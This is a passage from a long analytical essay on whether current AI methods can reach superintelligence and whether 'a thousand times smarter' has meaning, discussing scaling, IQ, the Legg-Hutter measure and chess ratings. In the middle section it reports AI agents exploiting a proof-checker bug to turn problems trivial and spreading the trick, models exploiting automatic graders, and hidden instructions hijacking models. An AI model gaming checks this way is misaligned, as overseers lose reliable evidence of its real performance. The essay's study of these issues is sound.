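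Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 essay, *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators*, that training on human text does not in principle limit a model to human ability, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists a large number followed by its two prime factors. The writer could have produced the line by multiplying two primes, which is easy, but a model that predicts the factors has to work backwards from the product, which is extremely hard. Scientific papers likewise report experimental results that surprised the researchers. In practice, very few lines on the internet are this hard to predict, and a model can probably improve its average score more easily by getting better at the rest.

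Genewein and colleagues discuss another version of the worry, which they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn concepts such as force from people who had already worked them out, and may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues think a modern model trained on the same quantity of text, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. No person could have done that from the same books either, so a fairer test would be whether the model could get as far as Newton did if it also had the astronomical measurements of Newton's time.

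The supply of text is also finite. Models have been growing faster than people write new text worth training on, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply will run out within this decade. If each model simply learns from the previous one's writing instead, progress levels off and the models may get worse.

In late 2024, The Information reported that companies were running out of good data and that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was coming to resemble older ones because it had trained partly on synthetic text. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts these reports and suggests a way out, which is to let a model think for longer, as OpenAI's o1 did. A company can spend a lot of computing on a hard question and train the next model on the best answers. These can be better than anything the model would write on its first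 attempt, but the method works only if somebody can tell which answers are best.

### Answers that can be checked

Reinforcement learning with an automatic check can take a model beyond imitation. If a proof-checking program accepts three of the model's thousand attempts at a proof, training on those three makes the model succeed more often in the next round, and its trainers can move on to harder problems. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in a similar way by playing against itself, which was possible because the rules determine who won.

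Suppose a model advises somebody on whether to leave a job. The result may take years to arrive, depends partly on luck, and can't be compared with what would have happened otherwise. A company can pay people to rate the advice, but the model then learns to give advice that raters like. If superhuman ability has to come from reinforcement learning, it will therefore probably appear first in mathematics and programming, and probably won't spread to judgement by itself.

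Karpathy thinks reinforcement learning is inefficient even where it works. In a late-2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called it "sucking supervision through a straw", because a model may take thousands of steps and receive a single score at the end. If the answer is right, training reinforces every step, including the wrong turns. People, by contrast, review their work and ask which parts helped. Most of the decade in his forecast for AGI is still ahead.

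The abilities of current systems are roughly as uneven as this argument predicts. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told NDTV that AI is "spiky", already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics but still short on common sense in places. He still thinks superintelligence could be only 12 to 18 months away, and expects AI's strategic thinking to improve if companies give it jobs such as running a business. Unevenness alone therefore does little to show whether present methods will stop short, since Turner and the sceptics both accept it but disagree about whether the weaker abilities will keep improving.

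A test of whether AI agents can do AI research bears more directly on the question, because research needs both engineering, which a computer can check, and judgement about what is worth doing. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the two results and rejected both. A repeat run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

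Sceptics would expect this pattern, but the evidence comes from two papers. The judges had already answered the questions themselves, which may have made them judge other answers more harshly, and companies have since released stronger models. This is still a better kind of evidence than a benchmark score, because experts judged the quality of the work.

There is also some evidence, from a sceptic, that training can tolerate poor checking. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) describes how his small team at the Allen Institute for AI trained a coding model without the computing power to test its training data properly. They took working software, picked a function at random and told a model that there was a bug somewhere downstream of it, even if there wasn't one. The model found something to change anyway. The team turned that change into a bug report, gave the model the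 report and the original code, and compared its second change with the first. They kept the example if the changed lines overlapped substantially, without running tests to check that the software still worked.

When the team specialised the resulting model on a particular body of code, it matched or beat the model that generated the data. So the answers used in training needn't all be correct. But the smaller model was mostly copying a stronger one, which is a way to catch up. Sceptics would have more reason to worry if loosely checked data produced a model better than any existing one.

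Progress beyond the best existing models faces what Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. Under intense training, models reach top scores on fixed tests and find the weak points in any automatic grader. People can't check a system that is better than they are by comparing its answers with their own, and they can't read enough of its work to judge it. If nobody can reliably tell a better answer from a worse one, improvement stalls, or the system gets better at exploiting the grader's faults.

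AI agents can cheat even in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Paglieri and colleagues had a group of AI agents prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. When the problems became difficult, one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it rewrite a problem into a trivial one. Other agents quickly picked up the trick and used it on other unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats. Paglieri and colleagues think the cheating could have been contained if the agents had been able to punish it.

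Genewein and colleagues see two possible ways forward. AI could generate its own tests, for example by having one system set problems for another, or researchers could use goals with no upper limit, such as scientific progress. Contests between systems can keep getting harder after people can no longer compete, as chess programs show. But chess has rules that decide the winner, and nobody has built an equivalent for general intelligence. Scientific progress is a better measure of what people want, but its results are hard to train on because they come slowly and rarely.

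### Learning after training

A model's weights don't change while people use it, so what a user tells it is kept only in saved notes or in its context, the text it processes to produce a reply. A new employee who makes a mistake will usually be better at the job within days, but the model can only have a note about the mistake added to its context.

LeCun and Karpathy both count the ability to keep learning among the main things missing from present systems. According to The News International, LeCun says that human-like intelligence needs a lasting memory of events and must learn from new experience. Developers could change a model's weights after every conversation, but new training can damage old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Serving millions of people would also be expensive if each had a separate version of the model.

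How much this matters depends on how much a frozen model can learn from its context. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, measures this with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score among leading models was 0.5%, according to the revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name scored 30.16%.

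*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, which determine what the model still has in view as a game goes on. The standard software works the same way for every company's models, and the foundation uses the lower score for comparisons. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test. The foundation said that it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI.

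Both results are evidence that a model with frozen weights can pick up something new. The 37-point gap suggests that much of what was still missing was better handling of memory, and that ordinary engineering supplied it. But a game is short, with clear feedback and few rules. Sceptics could accept the 99.9% and still doubt that a system with good notes would improve steadily over several years as a doctor or a manager. Genewein and colleagues note that some people use "continual learning" in a wide sense that includes saved notes and documents, so part of the disagreement is about what to call learning.

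### Errors that don't go away

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, argues that language models are too unreliable to lead to general intelligence. He says a model produces likely continuations of a text and has no separate store of facts to check them against. Making it larger makes errors rarer, but the user still can't tell which answers are wrong. He thinks general intelligence requires dependable reasoning, which larger models alone won't provide. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules.

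His record is mixed too. In March 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and ChatGPT and its successors have come out since. But his warning to the New York Times in December 2022 that the technology was unreliable, which he recalls in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, has held up much better. Genewein and colleagues still list invented facts among the problems that may turn out to be fundamental, although each generation of models has improved on them. One likely cause is that training text isn't labeled with how certain each statement is. In September 2026, Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*.

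Karpathy gave Patel a practical reason to expect slow progress on reliability. He led the AI work on self-driving at Tesla, where going from a demonstration that worked 90% of the time to 99% took about as much work as reaching 90%, and going from 99% to 99.9% took about as much again. Reliability matters most on long jobs. If a job has 100 steps and a single error ruins it, a system that gets 99% of steps right finishes only 37% of jobs, while one that gets 99.9% right finishes 90%.

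LeCun made a similar argument in 2023 about language models in particular. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens would almost never be right. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but models trained to reason often notice an error, go back and try something else. The testing organisation METR reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that one such model had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled human at least 16 hours.

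Unreliability does more damage in fields where answers are hard to check. A system that produces a correct proof once in a hundred attempts is a superb mathematician if a computer can discard the other ninety-nine. The same success rate would make it useless as a personal adviser, because the person asking couldn't tell which answer was the good one. Marcus's argument is therefore weak against a superhuman mathematician and much stronger against a superhuman adviser.

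### The cost of the next step

In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers accepts that larger models perform better but argues that equal steps of improvement require exponentially more resources. He says this was hidden while hardware got exponentially cheaper, but he thinks hardware has now stopped improving in any way that matters. He therefore expects each further step to multiply the resources needed until scaling becomes physically impossible. He estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

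Improvements in hardware matter so much because they can hold down the cost of each step. Suppose each step needs ten times as much computing as the last. If a dollar buys ten times as much computing by the time a company is ready for the next step, that step costs no more than the last. If prices stand still, a company that spent $1 billion on one step must spend $10 billion on the next, then $100 billion, then $1 trillion.

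On hardware, Dettmers says that a processor spends much of its effort moving data from memory to where it does the calculation, and that smaller transistors help with calculation far more than with movement. Most of the area of a modern chip already holds memory. By his account, the processors used for AI reached their best performance for the price around 2018, and gains since then came from changes that can each be made only once. One was to store numbers in fewer bits, first 16, then 8, then 4. Beyond that, he says, saving memory means giving up computing speed, and gaining speed means using more memory.

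The steady growth in computing power per dollar that Genewein and colleagues reported doesn't refute this, since Dettmers argues that the sources of that growth are used up. But if algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, two years of that would be worth about a tenfold increase in computing power, even if chips never improve again. Dettmers's case therefore also depends on improvements in algorithms running out, and he argues that they are. He says that the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, is already close to the best that physics allows, and that new ideas are mostly refinements of old ones. This is the weakest part of his case, because he offers no measurement of it.

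He also compares computers with the human brain, which he thinks can't grow because a pregnant woman couldn't eat enough to feed both her own brain and a baby's larger one. That limit, like the size of the birth canal, doesn't apply to data centres.

In a forum comment from his years as a doctoral student, tim_dettmers had already forecast an end to progress. He wrote that AGI would be physically impossible on ordinary computers, that hardware would hit hard limits "within a couple of years", and that models could become at most about a hundred times more capable. If capability is measured by computing, the largest training runs have since passed that limit, because they grow about fourfold a year and so reach a hundredfold in less than four years. But he added that he would expect AGI much sooner if it were allowed to make "stupid mistakes" and only had to beat people on average, which describes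 today's uneven systems rather well.

Dettmers's more recent deadline is the end of 2027. Progress hasn't appeared to plateau so far in 2026, and Epoch AI's index of general capability, updated for *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), kept rising at about its recent rate. He could still be right about scale, since some of those gains came from better training methods.

An earlier cost projection depends heavily on the method staying the same. *Intelligence Test* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counts how many times a system fails at a task before it succeeds. In this scheme, a system is autonomous at a task only if both the average number of failures and the variance, a measure of their spread, are finite. Either can be infinite if very long runs of failure are common enough. For example, if the chance of exactly *n* failures falls off in proportion to 1/*n*², the average is infinite.

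Zhan and colleagues found that most of the systems they tested did little better on complex tasks than working through possible answers blindly. Each tenfold increase in a model's size improved the result by roughly a fixed amount. If this trend continued, they projected, autonomy on general language tasks would need 10²⁶ adjustable numbers, or about 70 more years of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. Within two years, companies had made models much better at difficult problems by training them on tasks that a computer could check and letting them reason for longer. The projection may still have been accurate for progress through size alone.

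### Obstacles that fell

People who expect progress to continue can point to a long list of obstacles that models have overcome. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, cited leading models' poor scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, which it called a low bar that people clear easily. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first version. Progress also continued despite the data shortage of late 2024 and the problem described by LeCun's formula. Anyone who names a new obstacle now has to explain why it won't also be overcome in a year or two.

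The sceptics have a decent answer. In several of these cases the method changed, so they were right that the old method was insufficient, though wrong to assume that nothing would replace it. Some obstacles have also lasted. Models still invent facts, and instructions hidden in a web page or an email can still hijack them. Genewein and colleagues think this vulnerability may be unavoidable in a system that predicts its input well. Past successes are a good reason to expect that most obstacles will be overcome, but a single lasting one could be enough to make present methods stop short.

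On the question of checkable answers, a much larger version of the test by Kirgis and colleagues would be the most useful. Researchers could give agents and people the same hundred unpublished questions, from fields where no program can grade the work, and send the papers to reviewers who don't know which ones the agents wrote. The sceptics' account of judgement would look right if successive models got better at the engineering but reviewers kept rejecting their papers. It would be very hard to defend if reviewers began to favour the agents' papers more often than the human ones.

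A test of learning would take longer, because researchers would have to put a system with frozen weights into an unfamiliar job for a year alongside a human beginner, let it keep any notes it made, and see whether it was still improving in the twelfth month.

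## Whether "a thousand times smarter" has a meaning

LeCun and Dettmers think the executives' forecasts are wrong, but other critics think the forecasts are too vague to be true or false. Nobody has a quantity of intelligence to multiply by a thousand, so no discovery could show whether an AI was "a thousand times smarter" than a human. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, went further in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), calling even "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because he thinks intelligence consists of many separate abilities.

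Later in the same essay, though, Kelly remarked that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new without a particle collider. Readers understand him because the phrase can mean "enormously smarter". Son used it that way when he told shareholders that a hundred would do as well as ten thousand. The doubt is whether "a thousand times smarter" makes a different claim from "a hundred times smarter".

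### When a multiple makes sense

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by what people can sensibly do with the numbers. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. The runner in fourth place didn't necessarily take twice as long as the runner in second, and may have been only a tenth of a second behind.

An interval scale has equal steps but a zero chosen for convenience. On the Celsius scale, zero is the freezing point of water. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as big as the step from 20 to 30, but a day at 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as a day at 10. In Fahrenheit, the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36. On a ratio scale, such as length or weight, zero means there is none of the thing being measured. A ten-metre rope is twice as long as a five-metre rope, whether they are measured in metres or feet.

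Temperature now has a ratio scale too. Physicists found that heat is the motion of molecules and that the lowest possible temperature is about −273 °C. Measured from there, a day at 20 °C is about 3.5% hotter than a day at 10 °C. If someone understood intelligence that well, it might also get a true zero, and "a thousand times smarter" could then be true or false. So Kelly's "meaningless" may not always apply, but nobody has such a theory yet.

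### What an IQ score measures

Son's first figure, an IQ of 10,000, at least used an existing scale. On early tests, IQ was a ratio. The tester divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical fifteen-year-old had an IQ of 150. The formula broke down for adults. A forty-year-old with an IQ of 200 would have had to perform like a typical eighty-year-old, but adults' scores stop rising with age.

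Modern tests use rank instead. The publisher gives the test to a few thousand people, ranks their results and fits the ranking to a bell curve. The score is 100 + 15*z, where *z* is the number of standard deviations (a measure of how widely results spread) above the average. Someone who does better than 84% of people is one standard deviation above the average and gets 115. An IQ therefore measures how rare a performance is among people.

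| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People who reach it | Expected number alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 | 1.3 billion |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 190 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 260,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,400 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion | 0.1 |

With about 8.3 billion people alive, the highest IQ should be near 195. Real tests have a much lower limit, because a test's sample of a few thousand people will probably include nobody at 160, so the publisher can only extrapolate scores above those in the sample.

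Ten thousand times an IQ of 100 is an IQ of 1,000,000, which doesn't correspond to anything. Even Son's original 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average. The formula puts the rarity of that score at one person in a number with more than 94,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

The scale has no true zero either. An IQ of 0 is as rare as an IQ of 200, and it doesn't mean a complete lack of intelligence. The publishers could just as well have set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100. A person with an IQ of 130 would then score 700, which is 1.4 times the average instead of 1.3. It is doubtful that IQ is even an interval scale, because publishers chose to fit the scores to a bell curve, and nobody has shown that the step from 100 to 115 is the same amount of ability as the step from 145 to 160.

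A multiple can make sense on a ranking if "ten times smarter" means ten times rarer. Suppose a genius is one person in 10,000, which is an IQ of about 156. Someone ten thousand times smarter than a genius would then be one person in 100 million, with an IQ of about 184. Son can't have meant this, because about eighty people alive should already qualify.

We can also learn little about machines from IQ scores. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) points out that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and that this obviously doesn't make them AGI. The puzzles are useful for testing people because people who are good at them tend to be good at other things, but we can't assume that of a system built in a completely different way.

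### Whether intelligence has one dimension

The best evidence that intelligence has a single dimension comes from people. In the early twentieth century the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and attributed this to a general factor he called *g*. When abilities go together like this, a single number is a fair summary of them.

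Kelly objects that mental abilities don't rise and fall together across different kinds of mind. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, but nobody has a measurement that could do this. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly expects AI systems to differ from people in the same way, ahead on some abilities and behind on others.

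Kelly also asked AI experts for evidence that machine intelligence was doubling at regular intervals, and they agreed that they had no way to measure it. Kurzweil wrote back that AI advances by levels, and that each new level takes exponentially more computation than the last. His billionfold forecast therefore counted computation, while intelligence, by his own account, rises one level at a time. Because these levels have no known zero point, they form at best an interval scale, on which "a thousand times smarter" has no meaning.

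Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Turning this into one number requires a weighted list of task types. They argue that any such list is arbitrary, so whatever score one list gives a system, another equally plausible list will give it a very different score.

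Suppose a person scores 10 in mathematics and 10 in everyday judgement, and a machine scores 1,000 and 5. If the two subjects count equally, the machine's average is about 50 times the person's. If judgement gets 99% of the weight, the machine's average is about 1.5 times the person's. Multiplying the two scores and taking the square root, which gives more weight to weaknesses, makes the machine's result about seven times the person's. All three are reasonable ways to combine scores, and the ratios are meaningful only if each subject's scale has a true zero.

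Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI's "strange", because an AI can be superhuman at one task and make an error on the next that few people would make. They conclude that neither a ridiculous mistake nor a brilliant result on one kind of test shows whether a system has outstanding general intelligence. The point about mistakes counts against some of the sceptics, and the point about results counts against Wang, who generalises from a single mathematical proof to nearly every other field.

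*Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about charts that place AI on a line between a mouse and Einstein. It gives the example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write code and use dozens of languages but produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. One commenter replied that OpenAI's o3, released the day after the post, got the word count right. Another agreed that a single line describes present models badly, but expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, in which case the line would be good enough to show the overall trend.

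This last reply largely answers Kelly. If one system beats another at every task, any sensible weighting of the tasks will put it ahead, so "smarter" can have a clear meaning without a scale. "How many times smarter" still has no clear meaning, because different weightings would give different multiples.

A vast lead in intelligence doesn't require being better at every task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will ever lead at virtually everything, as long as it works so differently from a brain. But another commenter suggests that a chimpanzee would beat most people at choosing a safe route through the treetops, and nobody concludes from this that chimpanzees and people are about equally intelligent.

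Yudkowsky and Soares's reply also relies on the comparison with chimpanzees. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they grant that intelligence isn't one number, but call the gap between humans and chimpanzees clear and "qualitative". They are right that the lack of a unit doesn't limit how intelligent something can be. Musical ability has no unit either, but Bach was a far better musician than almost everyone else. Their reply defends "vastly more intelligent", but it doesn't support a figure such as a thousand or ten thousand times, because a qualitative gap has no number.

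Chilson and Schwitzgebel could still object that people judge the gap by the tasks people care about, which is unfair to chimpanzees and machines. This objection matters less for a companion, because its users are people who want help with human concerns.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, made the most serious attempt to put all intelligence on one scale. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reviewed the definitions psychologists had proposed and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This is close to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, but Legg and Hutter thought they had found a principled way to weight the environments.

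An agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a program, and an environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game or a job. They take turns: the agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number that shows how good the agent's situation is. In one of the paper's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

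The score for an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments that never pay out more than 1 in total.
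- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on an idealised computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

The weights favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. When a test asks for the number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents that make the simpler guess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but argues that Occam's razor doesn't justify these weights.

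The formula sensibly gives narrow machines low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would earn a very high reward at chess and almost nothing elsewhere. Its total would be tiny because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. A simple program that kept statistics on which actions had earned rewards would score higher.

### Why the score can't reach a thousand times

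The score covers every task a computer could set, as Son and Wang seem to need, but no agent can score above 1, because no environment gives a total reward above 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1. The highest score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every environment consistent with what it has seen and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

If a person scores 0.2 of the maximum, the best possible machine is five times as intelligent as that person. A machine could be a thousand times as intelligent only if the person scored no more than a thousandth of the maximum. Legg and Hutter didn't know what a person would score. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information, and they wondered whether some learning programs might come close to people overall.

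A small multiple on this scale could still correspond to a huge practical difference. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−100), or about one part in 10³⁰, and even the rules of chess take far more than 100 bits in any ordinary programming language. A machine that learned to cure every cancer might therefore add almost nothing to its score. The ceiling means that no machine can score a thousand times higher than a person who scores above a thousandth of the maximum, but it doesn't show that machines can be only slightly better than people.

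The scale also has no natural zero. Some environments give the full reward whatever the agent does, and others never give any, so every agent scores more than 0 and less than 1. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) think it natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores one half. No agent could then be twice as intelligent as the random one. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, an earlier, practical version of the measure, Legg and Veness (2011) let rewards run from −100 to +100, which puts the random agent at zero.

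If a person scores 0.6 on the first scale and a machine scores 0.9, the machine is 1.5 times as intelligent by that measure. On the second scale they score 20 and 80, which makes the machine four times as intelligent. The ratios differ because the scales put zero in different places, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. A thousandfold gap is possible on the second scale if the person does barely better than chance, but the multiple would mostly reflect how close the person's score was to zero.

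### A score that depends on the computer

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because nobody can calculate K in general. To prove that a program is the shortest description of something, one has to rule out every shorter program by running it to see what it produces. Some of these programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can distinguish them from programs that are just slow to finish. A researcher may keep finding shorter descriptions without ever knowing whether the latest is the shortest.

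AIXI is even further out of reach. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can settle on AIXI's choices, even if it can keep revising its guesses forever. With such revision, a program can settle on the choices of an agent whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of AIXI's. According to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force versions of such programs would need very rapidly increasing amounts of computing for each equal gain in score.

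Legg and Veness avoided part of the problem by sampling. They generated random programs in a language with eight basic symbols, used each program as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent earned. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so the sampling weights the environments automatically. Legg and Veness discarded any environment that took more than 1,000 steps of calculation in a turn.

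The intelligence score still depends on the language used to describe environments. In a language designed for handling lists, environments built from lists have short descriptions and therefore large weights, so an agent that is good with lists scores well. Changing the language, or reference machine, changes a description's length by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. Mathematicians usually treat that difference as a detail, but it matters for the score because a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

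Leike and Hutter described an extreme case, a set of weights that gives 99.9% of the total to an environment where one first action leads to full reward forever and the other leads to none. Every agent then scores either more than 0.999 or less than 0.001. By this measure, one agent can be about a thousand times as intelligent as another just because it made the right first move.

Leike and Hutter also proved that any program, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the top of the scale as one likes if the right reference machine is chosen. With other machines, AIXI scores near the bottom. They made these examples deliberately extreme and consider the machines unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to find one by comparing how easily different machines can simulate one another, but his calculation had no solution.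 Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective".

Legg and Veness were more hopeful. They expected the choice of reference machine to matter, but not enough to make a useful test impossible. They suggested that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each kind of problem comes up about as often in the test as in life. This would also address an objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the best agent across all possible worlds needn't be the best in this one. For example, people would rather ride in a car driven by Google's self-driving system than by AIXI, because Google's system starts out knowing about roads.

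Genewein and colleagues suggest giving more weight to tasks that interest humans now or will in the future. This would make the score more relevant to people, but someone would have to decide which tasks those are and how much each counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to Model X would then apply again.

### A threshold instead of a multiple

Even *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter worked on with Genewein, uses their score only as a guide. It treats machine intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at the far end, but doesn't assign a score to people, AGI or superintelligence. Instead, it sets a threshold for superintelligence. The system has to outperform tens of thousands of experts, who have ten years and the technology of 2010, on virtually all tasks.

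Genewein and colleagues fixed the date because people can do more as their tools and textbooks improve. A large enough group with no limit on its technology could even build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer. They also considered defining a system as superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes no difference to the result. They rejected this definition partly because people might keep improving themselves with AI, which could make the standard much harder to meet.

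Thirty thousand experts working for ten years would put in 300,000 years of work, and the system would have to do better in about a year. That tenfold gain in speed is the only multiple in the definition, and it makes sense because time has a true zero. A multiple of people would also make sense, because people can be counted, but Son ruled out that reading at the 2024 shareholders' meeting.

Genewein and colleagues also allow for a system that reaches expert level in every field without surpassing the experts in any of them. They would place it between AGI and superintelligence. No person is an expert in everything, so such a system would be more capable overall than any individual, but no better than a specialist in that specialist's field.

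Nobody can run the human side of the test, which would mean giving tens of thousands of experts the tools of 2010 and waiting ten years. The nearest substitute is to choose a problem that a whole field worked on for ten years, give the system only what people knew at the start, and see whether it gets further in one year than the field did in ten. It would be hard to keep later discoveries out of the training data, and one success would be weak evidence about virtually all tasks.

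Two systems could both meet the definition, but it gives no way to rank them. To compare them, researchers would need a measure of a particular ability, such as an Elo rating or a time horizon. Chess players earn Elo ratings from their results against one another, and a time horizon is the length of job that a system can finish.

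## Measurements that extend past the human range

IQ scores stop meaning anything near 195, because there are no more people to rank. Some other measures compare machines with one another, with sets of problems or with a clock, so they still work when people can no longer compete. A few even have a true zero, which makes it legitimate to say "a thousand times" about winning odds or hours of work, but it is harder to turn such a ratio into a claim about intelligence.

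### Chess ratings

Chess players use a rating system designed by Arpad Elo. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, by more when the result was a surprise. A win scores one point and a draw scores half a point. If two ratings differ by *D*, the stronger player is expected to score 10^(*D*/400) points for every point the weaker one scores.

| Rating gap | Points for the stronger player per point for the weaker | Stronger player's share of the points |
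|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1,600 | 10,000 | 99.99% |

Chess ratings can go past the human range because chess programs can play each other. If one program outscores a second by ten to one, and the second outscores a grandmaster by ten to one, the rating formula makes the first a hundred-to-one favourite over the grandmaster, even if they never play.

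Magnus Carlsen reached the highest classical chess rating of any human, 2,882, in 2014. Computer-chess lists put the strongest engine, Stockfish, at around 3,650. With that 768-point lead, Stockfish should score about 83 game points for each one Carlsen scores. An engine would need a rating of 4,082 to outscore him a thousand to one.

The two ratings come from separate pools of players, though. Only rating differences within a pool predict results, so adding 200 points to every engine would not change any prediction about games between engines, but it would raise Stockfish's apparent advantage over Carlsen from 83:1 to about 263:1. Games between people and engines could show how the two scales relate, but top players have played hardly any serious ones since the mid-2000s.

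Draws affect the ratio even more. If Carlsen played 500 games against Stockfish, drew one and lost the rest, he would have half a point to the engine's 499.5, a ratio of 999 to 1. With ten draws the ratio would be 99 to 1, and with none it would be infinite. A claim that the engine is a thousand times better than Carlsen therefore depends on whether he can draw one game in 500.

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so even a perfect player can win only when the opponent errs. Once an engine exploits every error, making it stronger hardly changes how often it wins. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the best engines would never lose to a person in any number of games, but that people would hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess. Strong engines draw against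 each other so often that organisers start their tournament games from lopsided positions, and the gaps between engines then depend partly on which positions the organisers pick.

The ratio also depends on what counts as one contest, even when skill stays the same. A player who wins 60% of games, with no draws, is a 1.5-to-1 favourite in a single game but nearly a 50-to-1 favourite in a 101-game match.

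The arithmetic also works for other contests, such as websites where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Odds of a thousand to one would mean that voters preferred one chatbot 1,000 times out of 1,001. Because tastes differ, a chatbot might be far more capable than its rival and never get close to those odds. Winning is a good measure of chess ability because being good at chess is nearly the same thing as beating people at it, but most of what people want from intelligence isn't a contest.

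### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each score depends on both the model's ability and the test's difficulty, so a computer looks for the set of abilities and difficulties that best fits all the scores at once.

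Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
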